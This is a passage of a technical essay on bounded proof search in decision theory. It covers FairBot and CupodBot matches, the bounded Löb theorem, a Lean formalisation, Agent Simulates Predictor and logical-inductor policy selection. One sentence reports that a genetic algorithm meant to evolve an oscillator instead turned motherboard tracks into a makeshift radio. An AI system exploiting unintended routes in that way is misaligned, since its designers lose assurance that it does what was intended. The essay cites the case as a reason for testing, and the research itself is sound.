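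The question is open because a short enough proof would also give an unusually short consistency proof, and nobody knows whether consistency proofs that short exist. PA refutes the claim that FairBot is CupodBot, so any short proof of a contradiction in PA could be extended slightly into a proof of that claim. Proving that the claim has no proof of at most k symbols therefore shows that PA has no proof of a contradiction within a slightly lower limit. More precisely, Duclaux and colleagues show that if FairBot succeeds for a large k, then their theory proves ¬□ₙ⊥ for some n = k − O(log k), in k + O((log k)²) symbols.

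This difficulty comes from how CupodTrollBot compares the two programs. If it compared them symbol by symbol, PA could reproduce the comparison in a proof much shorter than k when k is large. FairBot would then find a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates, and would cooperate too. Two versions of CupodTrollBot that act the same way against every opponent can therefore receive different treatment from FairBot.

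### FairBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when FairBot plays CupodBot, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, at least for large k. Symmetry alone doesn't prove that they take opposite actions. The two programs look like mirror images, but they use the same proof checker, and exchanging C and D in their code doesn't exchange them inside the checker.

Duclaux and colleagues complete it by choosing a theory that treats the two actions alike. The theory has an axiom that one of its two action constants is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. It also includes the same axiom with the constants exchanged.

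Exchanging the two constants throughout any proof in this theory gives a proof with the same number of symbols. Each logical step is still valid, the axioms of PA don't mention the constants, and the extra axiom turns into its other version. So a sentence has a proof of at most k symbols if and only if the exchanged sentence does.

The remaining technical problem is that sentences refer to programs by code numbers, and exchanging the two constants doesn't change an ordinary numeral. Duclaux and colleagues therefore build each program's name partly out of the constants, so that exchanging them in FairBot's name gives CupodBot's name.

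The outcome follows in a few steps:

1. FairBot's target is "CupodBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. Exchanging the actions turns this into "FairBot defects against CupodBot", which is CupodBot's target.
3. The two targets have proofs of at most k symbols under exactly the same conditions, so the two searches both succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect. But FairBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates, which contradicts soundness.
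5. Both searches therefore fail, and both programs take their default actions. FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds at every budget because the argument doesn't require an estimate of proof length. Like AntiBot, both programs fail to find a proof of a true sentence, whatever the budget: CupodBot does cooperate, and FairBot does defect.

The proof applies to this particular theory. If an axiom instead set "cooperate" equal to 0 and "defect" equal to 1, exchanging the constants would make that axiom false, so the third step would need another justification.

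### A program that always defects

Critch and colleagues also describe DIMCID, a program meant to defect only against opponents that would exploit it. It searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. In their Example 5.3(a), which they mark as easy, DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot.

The bounded Löb theorem shows this is wrong when k is large. For any opponent, let p be the sentence that DIMCID defects against that opponent.

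1. A proof of p gives a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" in a few more symbols, because p makes the first half false.
2. So if p has a proof of at most k/2 symbols and k is large enough, DIMCID finds a proof of its target and defects. PA can prove this for all such k, which gives □_(k/2) p → p.
3. By the bounded Löb theorem, PA proves p for every k above some threshold.

DIMCID therefore defects against every opponent if its budget is large enough, and its match with CooperateBot ends in (D, C). Duclaux and colleagues point out that DIMCID behaves just like DefectBot. The conditional DIMCID proves about CooperateBot is spurious, like the false payoffs in 5-or-10.

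The correction also settles one of the open problems in the 2022 paper. Since DIMCID always defects for large k, FairBot can't prove that DIMCID cooperates, so both defect when they play each other.

The cooperative counterpart, CIMCIC, cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". It doesn't have the same fault, because this conditional follows from a proof that both players cooperate, but not from a proof that CIMCIC does. By the bounded Löb theorem, two CIMCICs therefore cooperate for large k, as do CIMCIC and FairBot. When CIMCIC plays CupodBot, Critch and colleagues could rule out only one of the four outcomes. Duclaux and colleagues reduce the choice among the other three to two questions about whether certain proofs fit within k symbols. A yes to either would again imply a very short consistency proof.

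### Checking the results by computer

Errors like the one in Example 5.3(a) are easy to make, because the outcome of a match can depend on a few symbols or on whether a conditional is true for the intended reason. Duclaux and colleagues therefore formalised their results in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Every proof is complete, and none uses axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

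Language models wrote most of the code, but the kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it. It can't check whether the definitions express the intended meaning, so a reader still has to examine ten basic definitions, including those of the theory, proof length, bounded provability and what a program does in a match, and trust the existing logic library they rest on.

Each outcome is a theorem in Lean about what the programs would do. Lean doesn't run the searches, which would take far too long. About 96,000 of the lines prove a single fact, the polynomial bound on certificate length that stage 4 of the bounded Löb theorem requires. The proof that two FairBots cooperate therefore no longer rests on an unproved assumption about this theory.

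The main table of results covers twelve programs, which makes 78 pairs, including each program against a copy of itself. The authors determine the outcome for 69 of them. For each of the other nine, they prove what happens if a certain proof fits within the budget and what happens if it doesn't.

By a stated convention, the tables treat the open cases as if the proof does not fit. FairBot's match with CupodTrollBot therefore appears as (D, C), and a separate table shows two bounded PrudentBots defecting against each other. Neither result is a theorem, and if the proof does fit, both matches end in mutual cooperation.

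If someone proved that no consistency proofs are short enough for these matches, the convention would be correct for all large k. A proof that they do exist would not by itself determine the outcomes of the matches, because each program would still have to fit the rest of its argument into the same k symbols.

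## Predictors that have less time than the agent

Two FairBots with the same budget cannot reproduce each other's searches. A different problem arises when one program can search far enough to work out everything the other does. In April 2010 Gary Drescher described a case, now called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the program with more computing power ends up with less money. He credited Wei Dai and others, who had already discussed Prisoner's Dilemmas with a similar difficulty. Slepnev's *Example decision theory problem* (2011) presented Drescher's case along with a formal version.

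The setting is again Newcomb's problem, with 1,000 in the first box and either 1,000,000 or nothing in the second. Drescher's predictor, unlike the one Slepnev's oracle agent faces, has too little time to run the agent, so it reasons about the agent's code in general terms. The agent has enough time to simulate this reasoning in full.

### A long search and a short one

Suppose the predictor checks every string of at most N symbols for a PA-proof of A = 1, the sentence that A takes only the second box. If it finds a proof, it fills that box, and otherwise it leaves the box empty. A checks every string up to its own length limit for proofs that an action yields a particular payoff, then takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. Because PA is sound, A receives that payoff.

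We first give A a budget M large enough to trace the predictor's whole search. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, that search covers more than 50ᴺ strings, so M must be even larger.

1. The predictor halts, so PA can prove by tracing its run that the second box contains some amount X.
2. A finds this proof, and with it A = 1 → U = X and A = 2 → U = X + 1,000.
3. A receives the highest payoff it has proved, which is at least X + 1,000. Taking one box pays only X, so A takes both.
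4. Since A = 1 is false, it has no proof. The predictor leaves the second box empty, and A gets 1,000.

By the time A compares its actions, X is a fixed number that appears in both payoffs. Taking both boxes therefore looks better by 1,000, whatever X is.

Now give A a budget of only k = 1,000,000 symbols, and let N be 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

1. A checks about 10¹⁶⁹⁸⁹⁷⁰ strings, so PA can write out A's whole run in fewer than N symbols.
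2. If A takes one box, the predictor therefore finds a proof of A = 1 and fills the second box. This argument only describes A's run and doesn't trace it, so it can be short. Assume that it fits within a million symbols. A then finds a proof of A = 1 → U = 1,000,000.
3. A never finds a payoff of 1,001,000. If it did, it would receive that amount, which requires taking both boxes when the second is full. But the predictor fills the second box only if it has proved that A takes one.
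4. The highest payoff A has proved is therefore 1,000,000. A takes one box and gets it.

| | A searches up to k symbols | A searches up to M symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Can A trace the predictor's search? | No | Yes |
| Does A = 1 have a proof within N? | Yes | No, because it is false |
| Second box | Full | Empty |
| A's payoff | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The difference between the agents disappears if the predictor has no limit on its search and continues until it proves what A does. The search eventually succeeds because A halts. PA proves A = 1 → □(A = 1) for any program A that halts, so even the agent with budget M has a short proof that one box pays 1,000,000, and it takes one box. When the predictor has a budget, A must instead prove A = 1 → □_N(A = 1). The agent with budget k can prove this quickly. The agent with budget M can't prove it within its budget, because it would then have proved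 that one box pays 1,000,000 and would receive that amount. An analysis that uses only □ therefore implies that both agents take one box.

### When the predictor finds no proof

One objection to Slepnev's post was that the problem is underspecified, because it doesn't state what the predictor does if it finds no proof either way. This default matters, and so does the predictor's theory. Slepnev's formal version gives the predictor what he called an "epistemic advantage", an axiom that the agent's theory is consistent. The agent with budget M then gets these payoffs:

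| Predictor's rule | Predictor uses PA | Predictor uses PA + ¬□⊥ |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the second box only after proving A = 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fill it unless there is a proof of A = 2 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

In the second row, a predictor that uses PA can't find a proof of A = 2. If such a proof had at most N symbols, A would find it too and could derive the spurious sentence A = 1 → U = 1,001,000. A would then take one box, which contradicts the proof. So the predictor fills the second box, and A takes both.

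With the extra axiom, the predictor has a short proof of A = 2. It can reason that A will prove that the second box is worth some amount X, and hence that taking both boxes pays X + 1,000. A would take one box only if it had also proved that doing so pays at least X + 1,000. PA would then prove A ≠ 1. But PA would also prove A = 1 by tracing A's run, and the axiom rules out such a contradiction.

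A commenter called the advantage unfair because A can't have a corresponding axiom about the predictor's theory. If each theory proved the other's consistency, each would also prove its own, and by Gödel's second theorem both would be inconsistent. But the objection doesn't apply to the first row, where A gets only 1,000 even from a predictor that uses PA.

### Stronger axioms and longer searches

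The agent may do better when it has stronger axioms and the predictor searches further. Patrick LaVictoire's *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents a model by Slepnev that separates these two advantages. One side uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, with a budget of N symbols. The other searches PA's proofs without a limit. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so for any program P that provably halts within N steps, ZFC can prove in about log N symbols that P outputs 1 if and only if PA proves that it does.

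If the agent uses ZFC and the predictor uses PA, the agent can prove that the predictor will predict its action correctly. It tries payoffs from the highest down, finds no proof that any action yields 1,001,000, then finds a proof that taking one box yields 1,000,000, so it takes one box. If the agent uses PA and the predictor uses ZFC, the agent can prove in PA what the predictor does, and it takes both boxes whether the second is full or empty. The predictor can prove this in ZFC in a few steps, so it leaves the second box empty.

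One commenter suggested that the agent may be right to take both boxes in the second case, since its theory doesn't prove that the predictor's theory is consistent. The commenter still found it worrying that PA proves that taking one box pays 0 and doesn't also prove that it pays 1,000,000. As in Fallenstein's variant of 5-or-10, the agent has exactly one payoff for each action and no sign that anything is wrong.

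*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's that replaces the budgets on both sides with oracles. One oracle determines whether ZFC proves a given sentence. The other does the same for PA with every true sentence of the form "every number passes this mechanical test" added as an axiom. "ZFC has no proof of φ" has this form, so the second oracle can determine both the positive and negative answers of the first. As with budgets, the agent takes one box if it has the ZFC oracle and the predictor has the other, and takes both boxes if they swap. Oracles therefore don't solve the problem, because an agent that can work out the predictor's answer still gets 1,000 even when neither side has a time limit.

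### Stopping in time

In the limited predictor problem, a simpler version from March 2012, the predictor simulates the agent for N steps. If the agent hasn't finished by then, the predictor assumes the agent will take both boxes. An agent with a halting oracle does well if the predictor can run its code, including the oracle calls, because the oracle does the long searches and the agent needs few steps.

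An ordinary program may be unable to finish in time, because any proof about U must refer to U's code, which contains N. The number 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ takes only a few symbols to write as a power, but a random number of that size takes about 6.6 million binary digits. A proof that mentions it is at least that long, and an exhaustive search reaches proofs of that length only after about 10¹¹³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings. This is far more than N, so the simulation runs out of time before the search reaches such a proof. The agent with k = 1,000,000 therefore depends on N having a short description.

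An agent could also set its own stopping point, as in *A model of UDT without proof limits*. Once that agent has found payoff proofs of up to L symbols, it continues searching up to a larger proof length, such as 10ᴸ symbols. If it can prove how long it will run, it can take one box whenever the predictor's step limit, N, exceeds that running time. But even if L is only 1,000, the agent has to check every string of up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols, which takes more than 50^(10¹⁰⁰⁰) steps. It would still be running long after a predictor limited to 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps had stopped.

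A fixed early stop has a different drawback. In the 5-or-10 problem with a long computation, a limit of a million symbols can make the agent take a₅ when a longer search would have earned it 10. The designer wants one rule that stops the search early in Newcomb's problem but continues it in this one.

After a million symbols, though, the two problems look similar. In each, A has proved a payoff and can see from U's code that U might pay more, 1,001,000 in one case and 10 in the other. Telling A to stop once it has proved a payoff of 1,000,000 would only replace one arbitrary constant with another, because the designer would have to know the payoffs to choose it.

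According to a comment on *Predictable Exploration*, an agent could work this out for itself only by reaching a point early enough that the predictor could still prove its action if it acted then, but late enough that the agent can prove the predictor makes no false predictions within the predictor's limited time. Without that proof, the agent cannot rule out getting the money from both boxes. The commenter thought it very unlikely that any proof length meets both conditions, and cited Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem.

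Known bounds on consistency proofs suggest the same conclusion. The obvious way to show that a predictor using PA makes no false predictions is to prove that PA reaches no contradiction within about N symbols. By Friedman's theorem, such a proof has at least about Nᵋ symbols, which is 10¹²⁵⁰⁰⁰ when N = 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ and ε = 1/16. An exhaustive search that PA can trace within N symbols covers only proofs of about log N symbols, here little more than a million. A heuristic prover can reach longer proofs in the same time, so this comparison doesn't rule out every agent.

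### Choosing a policy before thinking

Some researchers have tried to avoid this obstacle by replacing proofs with the probabilities of logical induction, which a program called a logical inductor improves as it runs. Abram Demski explains in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (December 2017) that with proofs, the agent has more computing power and the predictor has stronger axioms. An inductor that runs long enough learns to trust the results of stronger theories, so with logical induction the two sides differ only in how long they run.

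Suppose the agent runs its inductor for n steps and the predictor runs its own for fewer, but still enough to learn the agent's habits over a long series of such problems. The agent can then see exactly what the predictor will do, so an agent that maximises expected payoff at step n takes both boxes. Demski instead has the agent consult its inductor at an even earlier step, f(n), before it knows what the predictor will do, and choose a policy, which is a rule for using what it learns later. The predictor has time to reproduce this choice and responds to it.

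Suppose the predictor fills the second box in proportion to its probability p that the agent takes one box. If the agent does so with probability p, its expected payoff is

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 1. The best policy is to take one box every time. If the predictor instead fills the box whenever p is at least 95 percent, the agent can take both boxes almost 5 percent of the time and average about 1,000,050.

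Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because everything depends on the choice of f. Early on, the inductor's beliefs are too poor to choose a policy. Later, it already knows the facts that the policy was supposed to ignore. He gives no principle for choosing a point in between, only results for n going to infinity. A more slowly growing f handles more of these problems but takes longer to reach reasonable policies. *Predictable Exploration* has the same gap, since it proposes deciding at the earliest stage at which a decision is sensible but does not define "sensible".

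In another problem, Troll Bridge, choosing earlier doesn't seem to help. A troll destroys a bridge if and only if the agent crosses it as one of its occasional experiments. Demski sketches an argument from Löb's theorem that, for any f that keeps growing, the agent eventually refuses to cross, though he says he hasn't checked the details.

Even so, inductors may have an advantage in choosing when to stop. The commenter who doubted that a suitable proof length exists thought a suitable time to stop quite likely exists for an inductor. An inductor can gradually come to trust the predictor from its record, without having to prove that the predictor is sound.

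### Whether the problem is fair

Newcomb's problem is fair, according to the paper that introduced functional decision theory (a relative of UDT), because the prediction depends only on what the agent decides. A problem that pays only agents who choose alphabetically is unfair by that standard. In January 2019 Chris Leong suggested in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* that this defence does not work for Agent Simulates Predictor, because the predictor can err about an agent whose algorithm is too complex for it. His post is the latest listed on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page.

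Two simple programs support Leong's view. The first always takes one box. The second searches for a PA-proof of at most N symbols that it takes one box, takes both if it finds such a proof, and otherwise takes one. Like AntiBot, the second program never finds the proof, so it takes one box too. But the predictor doesn't find the proof either, so the second program gets 0, while the first gets 1,000,000. The programs take the same action but receive different payoffs, so the problem isn't fair in the sense that Fallenstein's optimality theorem requires.

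Running time alone doesn't cause this difference. If a program counts to 50ᴺ and then always takes one box, there is a short proof that it takes one box, so the predictor that searches for proofs pays it in full. The predictor in the limited predictor problem simulates the agent for N steps and would give this program nothing.

One participant in the 2019 discussion had defined three roughly equivalent classes of fair problems, using single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. Agent Simulates Predictor fits none of them, and the participant knew of no suitable class for programs without oracles. Years earlier, a commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* had similarly said that the theory was good enough for fair problems, but that there was no good account of even slightly unfair ones such as Agent Simulates Predictor.

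Others replied that a problem deserves attention if it captures something real, and that this one is a simplified version of a bargaining game. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the game from a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein. A human and an agent that can fully simulate the human each write down an integer from 0 to 10. Each receives the number they wrote if the two numbers add up to at most 10, and otherwise both get nothing. A human who expects the agent to simulate them and choose the best response can write 9. The agent then writes 1, because any larger number would leave it with nothing. A human who couldn't count on being simulated would have less reason to risk writing 9.

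Leong accepted that such situations occur but thought that an agent built to do well in them would do badly elsewhere. The reply was that an agent could first identify the kind of problem it faces and then use whichever decision theory suits it. But the agent would have to identify the problem quickly enough for the predictor to follow, so it would again face the difficulty of knowing when to stop.

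Logical inductors provide another argument that the problem is fair. Suppose the agent and predictor meet many times, and both know what happened in every earlier round. An inductor eventually learns any consistent policy, whatever source code produces it, so in the long run the payoff depends only on the policy. This argument applies to the repeated game, but in a single round with a fixed budget N, the two one-boxing programs above still receive different payoffs.

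## Which notion a decision procedure should rest on

In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent with a budget of a million symbols gets 1,000,000, while Slepnev's oracle agent would work out what the predictor does, take both boxes and get only 1,000. Whether this counts against the oracle agent depends on what the agent is for. Some researchers use provability to define the best choice, others study only what a particular program finds, and others think proof is the wrong basis for either purpose.

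### Provability as the definition of the best choice

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue that someone who can't formally state what the best decision is probably isn't ready to build heuristics for finding it. They want a process that identifies an agent's best action from a description of the agent and its environment, though they accept that nobody could run it. They don't think testing can replace this process, because a system may meet situations its programmers never imagined. In their example, a genetic algorithm running on real hardware was supposed to evolve an oscillating circuit, but it turned tracks on the motherboard into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

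The next premise is that a definition should depend only on the decision problem. Length limits and search orders fail this condition because nothing in U determines them. Provability requires only a choice of theory. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev says this gives a notion of optimality relative to the agent's formal system, since the agent takes whichever action that system proves optimal, if there is one. A comment below the post explains that the aim was to define optimization mathematically, not yet to make a good optimizer.

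On this view, it doesn't matter that the agent needs an oracle. Soares and Fallenstein call this "forgivable" in a definition. To rely on exhaustive search is to treat finding a proof as if it were as easy as checking one, which ignores most of the difficulty of building an AI. Defenders of this view ignore it deliberately, because they regard the computation needed to find proofs as a separate problem from how an agent should use them.

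An agent that starts with a poor definition won't necessarily replace it with a good one, even though an intelligent program has reasons to improve its own decision procedure, so designers can't rely on the agent to correct it. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes. Suppose an agent that follows this theory will be copied and will then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy, with a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Before the copying, the theory gives the agent a reason to rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. After the copying, that reason is gone, because neither program's rewriting causes the other to rewrite itself. If the agent hasn't made the change by then, both programs defect.

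The main objection is that the provable payoffs can be the wrong ones. In Fallenstein's variant of 5-or-10, PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, and the oracle agent gets 5 when 10 was available. More computing power would not help, because the agent already has an oracle. The definition also gives no useful answer in a random environment where no action provably leads to a good outcome. Benson-Tilsen adds that the diagonal rule seems to make the agent sabotage its self-knowledge, and that it isn't clear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its code.

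Slepnev can reply that he claimed optimality only relative to a theory. But strengthening the theory doesn't help if U always refers to proofs in whatever theory the agent uses. Provability therefore gives a precise definition that works well on fair problems, where Fallenstein's optimality theorem applies, but it doesn't define the best choice in general.

### The specified search as the agent

Critch starts from the premise that agents able to find proofs of any length are "impossible to run on a physical computer". A program that can run has to act even when its search finds no proof. Critch and colleagues illustrate this with CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. DefectBot's defection is provable, but the proof doesn't fit in a budget of 10 characters, so a CupodBot with that budget cooperates and gets 0. With a budget of a billion characters, or about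 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds the proof, defects and gets 1.

Critch concludes that results about cooperation have to be proved for programs with budgets. In game theory, economists often assume that players are in equilibrium, meaning that none could do better by changing strategy alone. Critch and his colleagues later argued that this assumption makes little sense if the designers of two programs can't foresee the result of even one match.

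One can object that a description of a search includes no standard for judging it. In 5-or-10, some search orders lead A to take a₅. Calling this a mistake requires comparing the payoff with what a₁₀ would have paid, and the search order alone doesn't supply that comparison.

Critch's discussion of FairBot suggests comparing programs instead of actions. He imagines two FairBots on computers in separate rooms, about to print their answers at the same moment. Either could print "defect" without causally affecting the other, and would then get 3 instead of 2. But no program gets 3 against FairBot, so a designer who compares the payoffs of whole programs has no reason to prefer one that defects. This standard works for a given opponent or a fixed list of problems. It doesn't identify a best program for all problems, because for every decision theory there is a problem on which a simple program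 beats it.

Another, practical objection is that a designer can't determine what budget to use from theorems about sufficiently large budgets. Levine lists a version of this problem as open, asking how long the shortest proof of P can be if □P → P has a proof of k symbols. An explicit polynomial bound would let a designer use Löb's argument to calculate a sufficient budget, not just to show that one exists.

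The steps of Löb's proof suggest that the growth is polynomial, since the most demanding step certifies a proof not much longer than k symbols when P is short. A polynomial bound could still be too large to be practical. A bound of degree 16, for example, would allow about 10⁴⁸ symbols for a k of 1,000, ignoring constants. Levine suggests starting by implementing bounded search in a weak theory for two particular programs and recording the smallest budget at which they cooperate. The next question is whether that budget grows polynomially with the length of the programs.

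### Reasoning under logical uncertainty

Benson-Tilsen says he used deduction because it is easy to analyse. His goal is to understand agents that reason under uncertainty, including uncertainty about mathematics. Such an agent can know the laws of logic and a program's source code without knowing what the program outputs. Agents with limited time are often in this position.

The argument for logical uncertainty is that an agent able to deduce everything can deduce too much about itself, which is how spurious proofs arise. In Benson-Tilsen's model, only a search order that works much like the diagonal rule guarantees the best result. He takes this as small evidence that an agent with access to every logical consequence may have to limit its self-knowledge. An agent still uncertain about its output might consider each action without contradiction.

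People seem able to reason about impossible situations. Soares and Fallenstein point out that one can describe how the Internet's cryptography would fail if P equalled NP. That description would still seem correct after someone proved that P does not equal NP. In a formal system, by contrast, every conclusion follows from a refuted premise, so no conclusion is more valid than another.

In the probabilistic version that Benson-Tilsen discusses, the agent has a probability distribution over complete theories of the world. For each policy π, it computes the expected payoff given "my algorithm always follows π". It then picks the policy with the highest expected payoff.

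He also identifies the difficulty with this proposal. If the agent becomes certain that it won't take a₁₀, the probability of A = a₁₀ is 0. The conditional probability of U = 10 is then

P(U = 10 and A = a₁₀) / P(A = a₁₀) = 0/0,

which is undefined. The problem of spurious proofs has become a problem of dividing by zero. An analogue of the diagonal rule would take any action that has probability 0. But in one existing framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, Benson-Tilsen notes, this may only give those actions infinitesimal probability.

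An ordinary positive probability doesn't solve the problem either. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that almost always takes a worse action and takes the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Suppose the best action is worth 10, the worse one is worth 5, and a damaged agent loses 8 because it needs a reset. The expected value conditional on the best action is then 10 − 8 = 2, because the agent takes that action only when damaged. The worse action looks better at 5, although an undamaged agent would get 10 from the best one. The calculation is defined, but its result depends on what would make the agent take the action as well as on what the action leads to.

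In 2015 Soares and Fallenstein wrote that no satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty existed, so supporters could attribute these problems to an unfinished project. Logical induction has since supplied part of that theory, but it hasn't settled how an agent should choose. Demski's policy selection depends on an arbitrary early stopping point, and Troll Bridge suggests that Löb's theorem can also mislead an agent that uses probabilities.

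Giving up proof as the basis for decisions may therefore not avoid the effects described by Löb's theorem. Critch and colleagues list what the bounded theorem requires of a reasoner:

- a language that can express numbers and computable functions, and introduce abbreviations;
- a process for deriving beliefs from other beliefs;
- a way to represent those derivations and their cost.

They expect highly general reasoners, including ones that don't use formal proofs, to have these abilities. They also show that the result doesn't require certainty about the opponent's action. One of their programs searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. For large budgets and q of at least 0.5, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. With q = 0.9, that is 0.8, or 0.81 if their random draws are independent.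 But this result is about random actions, and the program still has to prove the probability, so it doesn't cover a reasoner that only estimates what another program will do.

Researchers who study proof-based agents may not expect practical systems to work by proof. In comments published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, someone at MIRI denied that the institute expects robust reasoners to be meaningfully analogous to logical ones. The systems they had in mind need not be like theorem provers "in any stronger sense than humans are". On that view, logic is a tool for studying a reasoner, whatever method the reasoner uses.

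### Defining, predicting and designing

Much of the disagreement comes from using one notion for three different purposes: defining the best choice in a problem, predicting what a given program will do, and designing a program to run.

Provability is a better basis for defining the best choice than a particular proof search, because the agent's budget and search order are not part of the problem. Provability is suitable only when the theory proves the right payoffs. When another program's time limit is part of U, as in Agent Simulates Predictor, the definition has to include that limit, because replacing □_N with □ in the predictor's code would change the problem.

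Someone predicting a program wants to know what the program's search will find, but can use proofs that the program can't. Their proof can have any length and use any theory they trust. For example, AntiBot's own search never finds a proof that AntiBot defects, but a few lines of reasoning from outside the search show that it does.

The designer of a program that will be run must specify every setting of the search, including the default action. If the program uses a heuristic prover, a failed search doesn't even show that no proof exists within the budget. Results about provability can still help the designer choose which statements the program should try to prove. For instance, they show that a program should look for proofs of cooperation, as FairBot does, because two programs that look for proofs of defection both defect.

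Slepnev is defining optimal choice and Critch is proving what programs do, so they need not disagree. Logical uncertainty matters most for designing agents, but it also matters for defining optimal choice where provability gives the wrong payoffs. There is still disagreement about whether designers should approximate the oracle agent. In Agent Simulates Predictor, raising an agent's budget until it can trace the predictor's search makes it act like the oracle agent, which lowers its payoff by 999,000. Designers who think this problem is fair have a reason not to aim for the oracle agent.

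### When a result carries over to a bounded search

In 2016 it seemed inevitable to Critch that the other agents studied without budgets would have bounded versions, and he thought every theorem of provability logic might too. By 2022 he and his colleagues said it was unclear whether existing logic was adequate for all of those agents. They asked for a version of provability logic that tracks the proof length needed at every □. With it, a program that already computes the outcomes of matches without budgets could also compute the budget each search needs.

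Without such a logic, one can still look for features that make a result likely to survive. The following test is an inference from the agents described so far, and it isn't a theorem. A result about unbounded provability plausibly carries over when three conditions hold:

- **The agent acts only on success.** The argument needs to show that certain searches find proofs, and never has to prove that a search fails. A success has a certificate of polynomial length, while the certificate for a failure may not fit within the budget.
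- **The argument is uniform in the budget.** One proof covers every large k, instead of a separate and possibly exponentially long check for each.
- **The budgets leave slack.** There is room for the proof, the certificate that it exists, and the steps that combine them. In Critch's theorem, the growth condition on f(k) provides this room.

The result is doubtful when the agent acts on a failed search, stops at the first proof it finds, or faces someone who reasons with a different budget. If it stops at the first proof, the search order matters, and PA may be unable to prove which of two proofs comes first. If the budgets differ, one side may be able to trace the other's entire search.

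Critch and colleagues give an example in which the agent acts on a failed search. They add a third action, "encroach", to the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that encroaches on a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets −2. Their proposed CDEBot cooperates if it can prove mutual cooperation, otherwise defects if it can prove mutual defection, and encroaches if both searches fail. To show that it reaches mutual defection with some opponent, one has to account for the failure of its search for mutual cooperation. They say it isn't clear how to apply the bounded Löb theorem in this case.

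The table applies the test to agents from the earlier sections.

| Result without budgets | Feature that matters | Likely to carry over? | What holds with budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two FairBots cooperate | Both act on success, and one argument covers all budgets | Yes | They cooperate above some unknown threshold |
| An agent that collects every payoff proof takes a₁₀ in 5-or-10 | It compares all its successes | Yes | It takes a₁₀ if the natural proof fits |
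| The oracle agent with the diagonal rule takes a₁₀ | It continues after a failed check, then stops at the first payoff | Doubtful | It takes a₁₀ if the natural proofs have at most N symbols and the check covers 2N + c |
| Benson-Tilsen's agent takes the safe action | It stops at the first hit | Doubtful | The result depends on the order of candidate proofs and what PA proves about it |
| PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot | It must prove that a search fails | Doubtful | Open when both searches use the same theory and budget |
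| FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates | Both act on failure | Doubtful | True at every budget in a theory that treats the actions alike |
| An agent takes one box if its predictor searches for a proof that it will | The predictor may have a different budget | Doubtful | False if the agent can trace the predictor's search |

"Doubtful" means that the original argument isn't enough, but the result may still hold for another reason. One example is the result that FairBot defects against CupodBot. Without budgets, CupodBot cooperates exactly when PA doesn't prove that FairBot defects. PA never proves that a sentence has no proof, so it can't prove that CupodBot cooperates. FairBot therefore defects. This argument fails with budgets, because when a bounded search fails, PA can prove that it fails. The bounded result required a different argument, which swaps cooperation and defection throughout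 a proof.

A program can also take the same action with and without a budget even when the provability of that action differs. Without a budget, AntiBot's target would be equivalent to the claim that the target has no proof, making it a Gödel sentence. AntiBot would defect, but PA wouldn't prove that it does. With a budget, AntiBot still defects, and PA proves that it does, but the proof is too long for AntiBot to find. This difference matters to a predictor with a larger budget, which can find a proof that the bounded version defects but can't find a PA-proof that the unbounded version does, because none exists.
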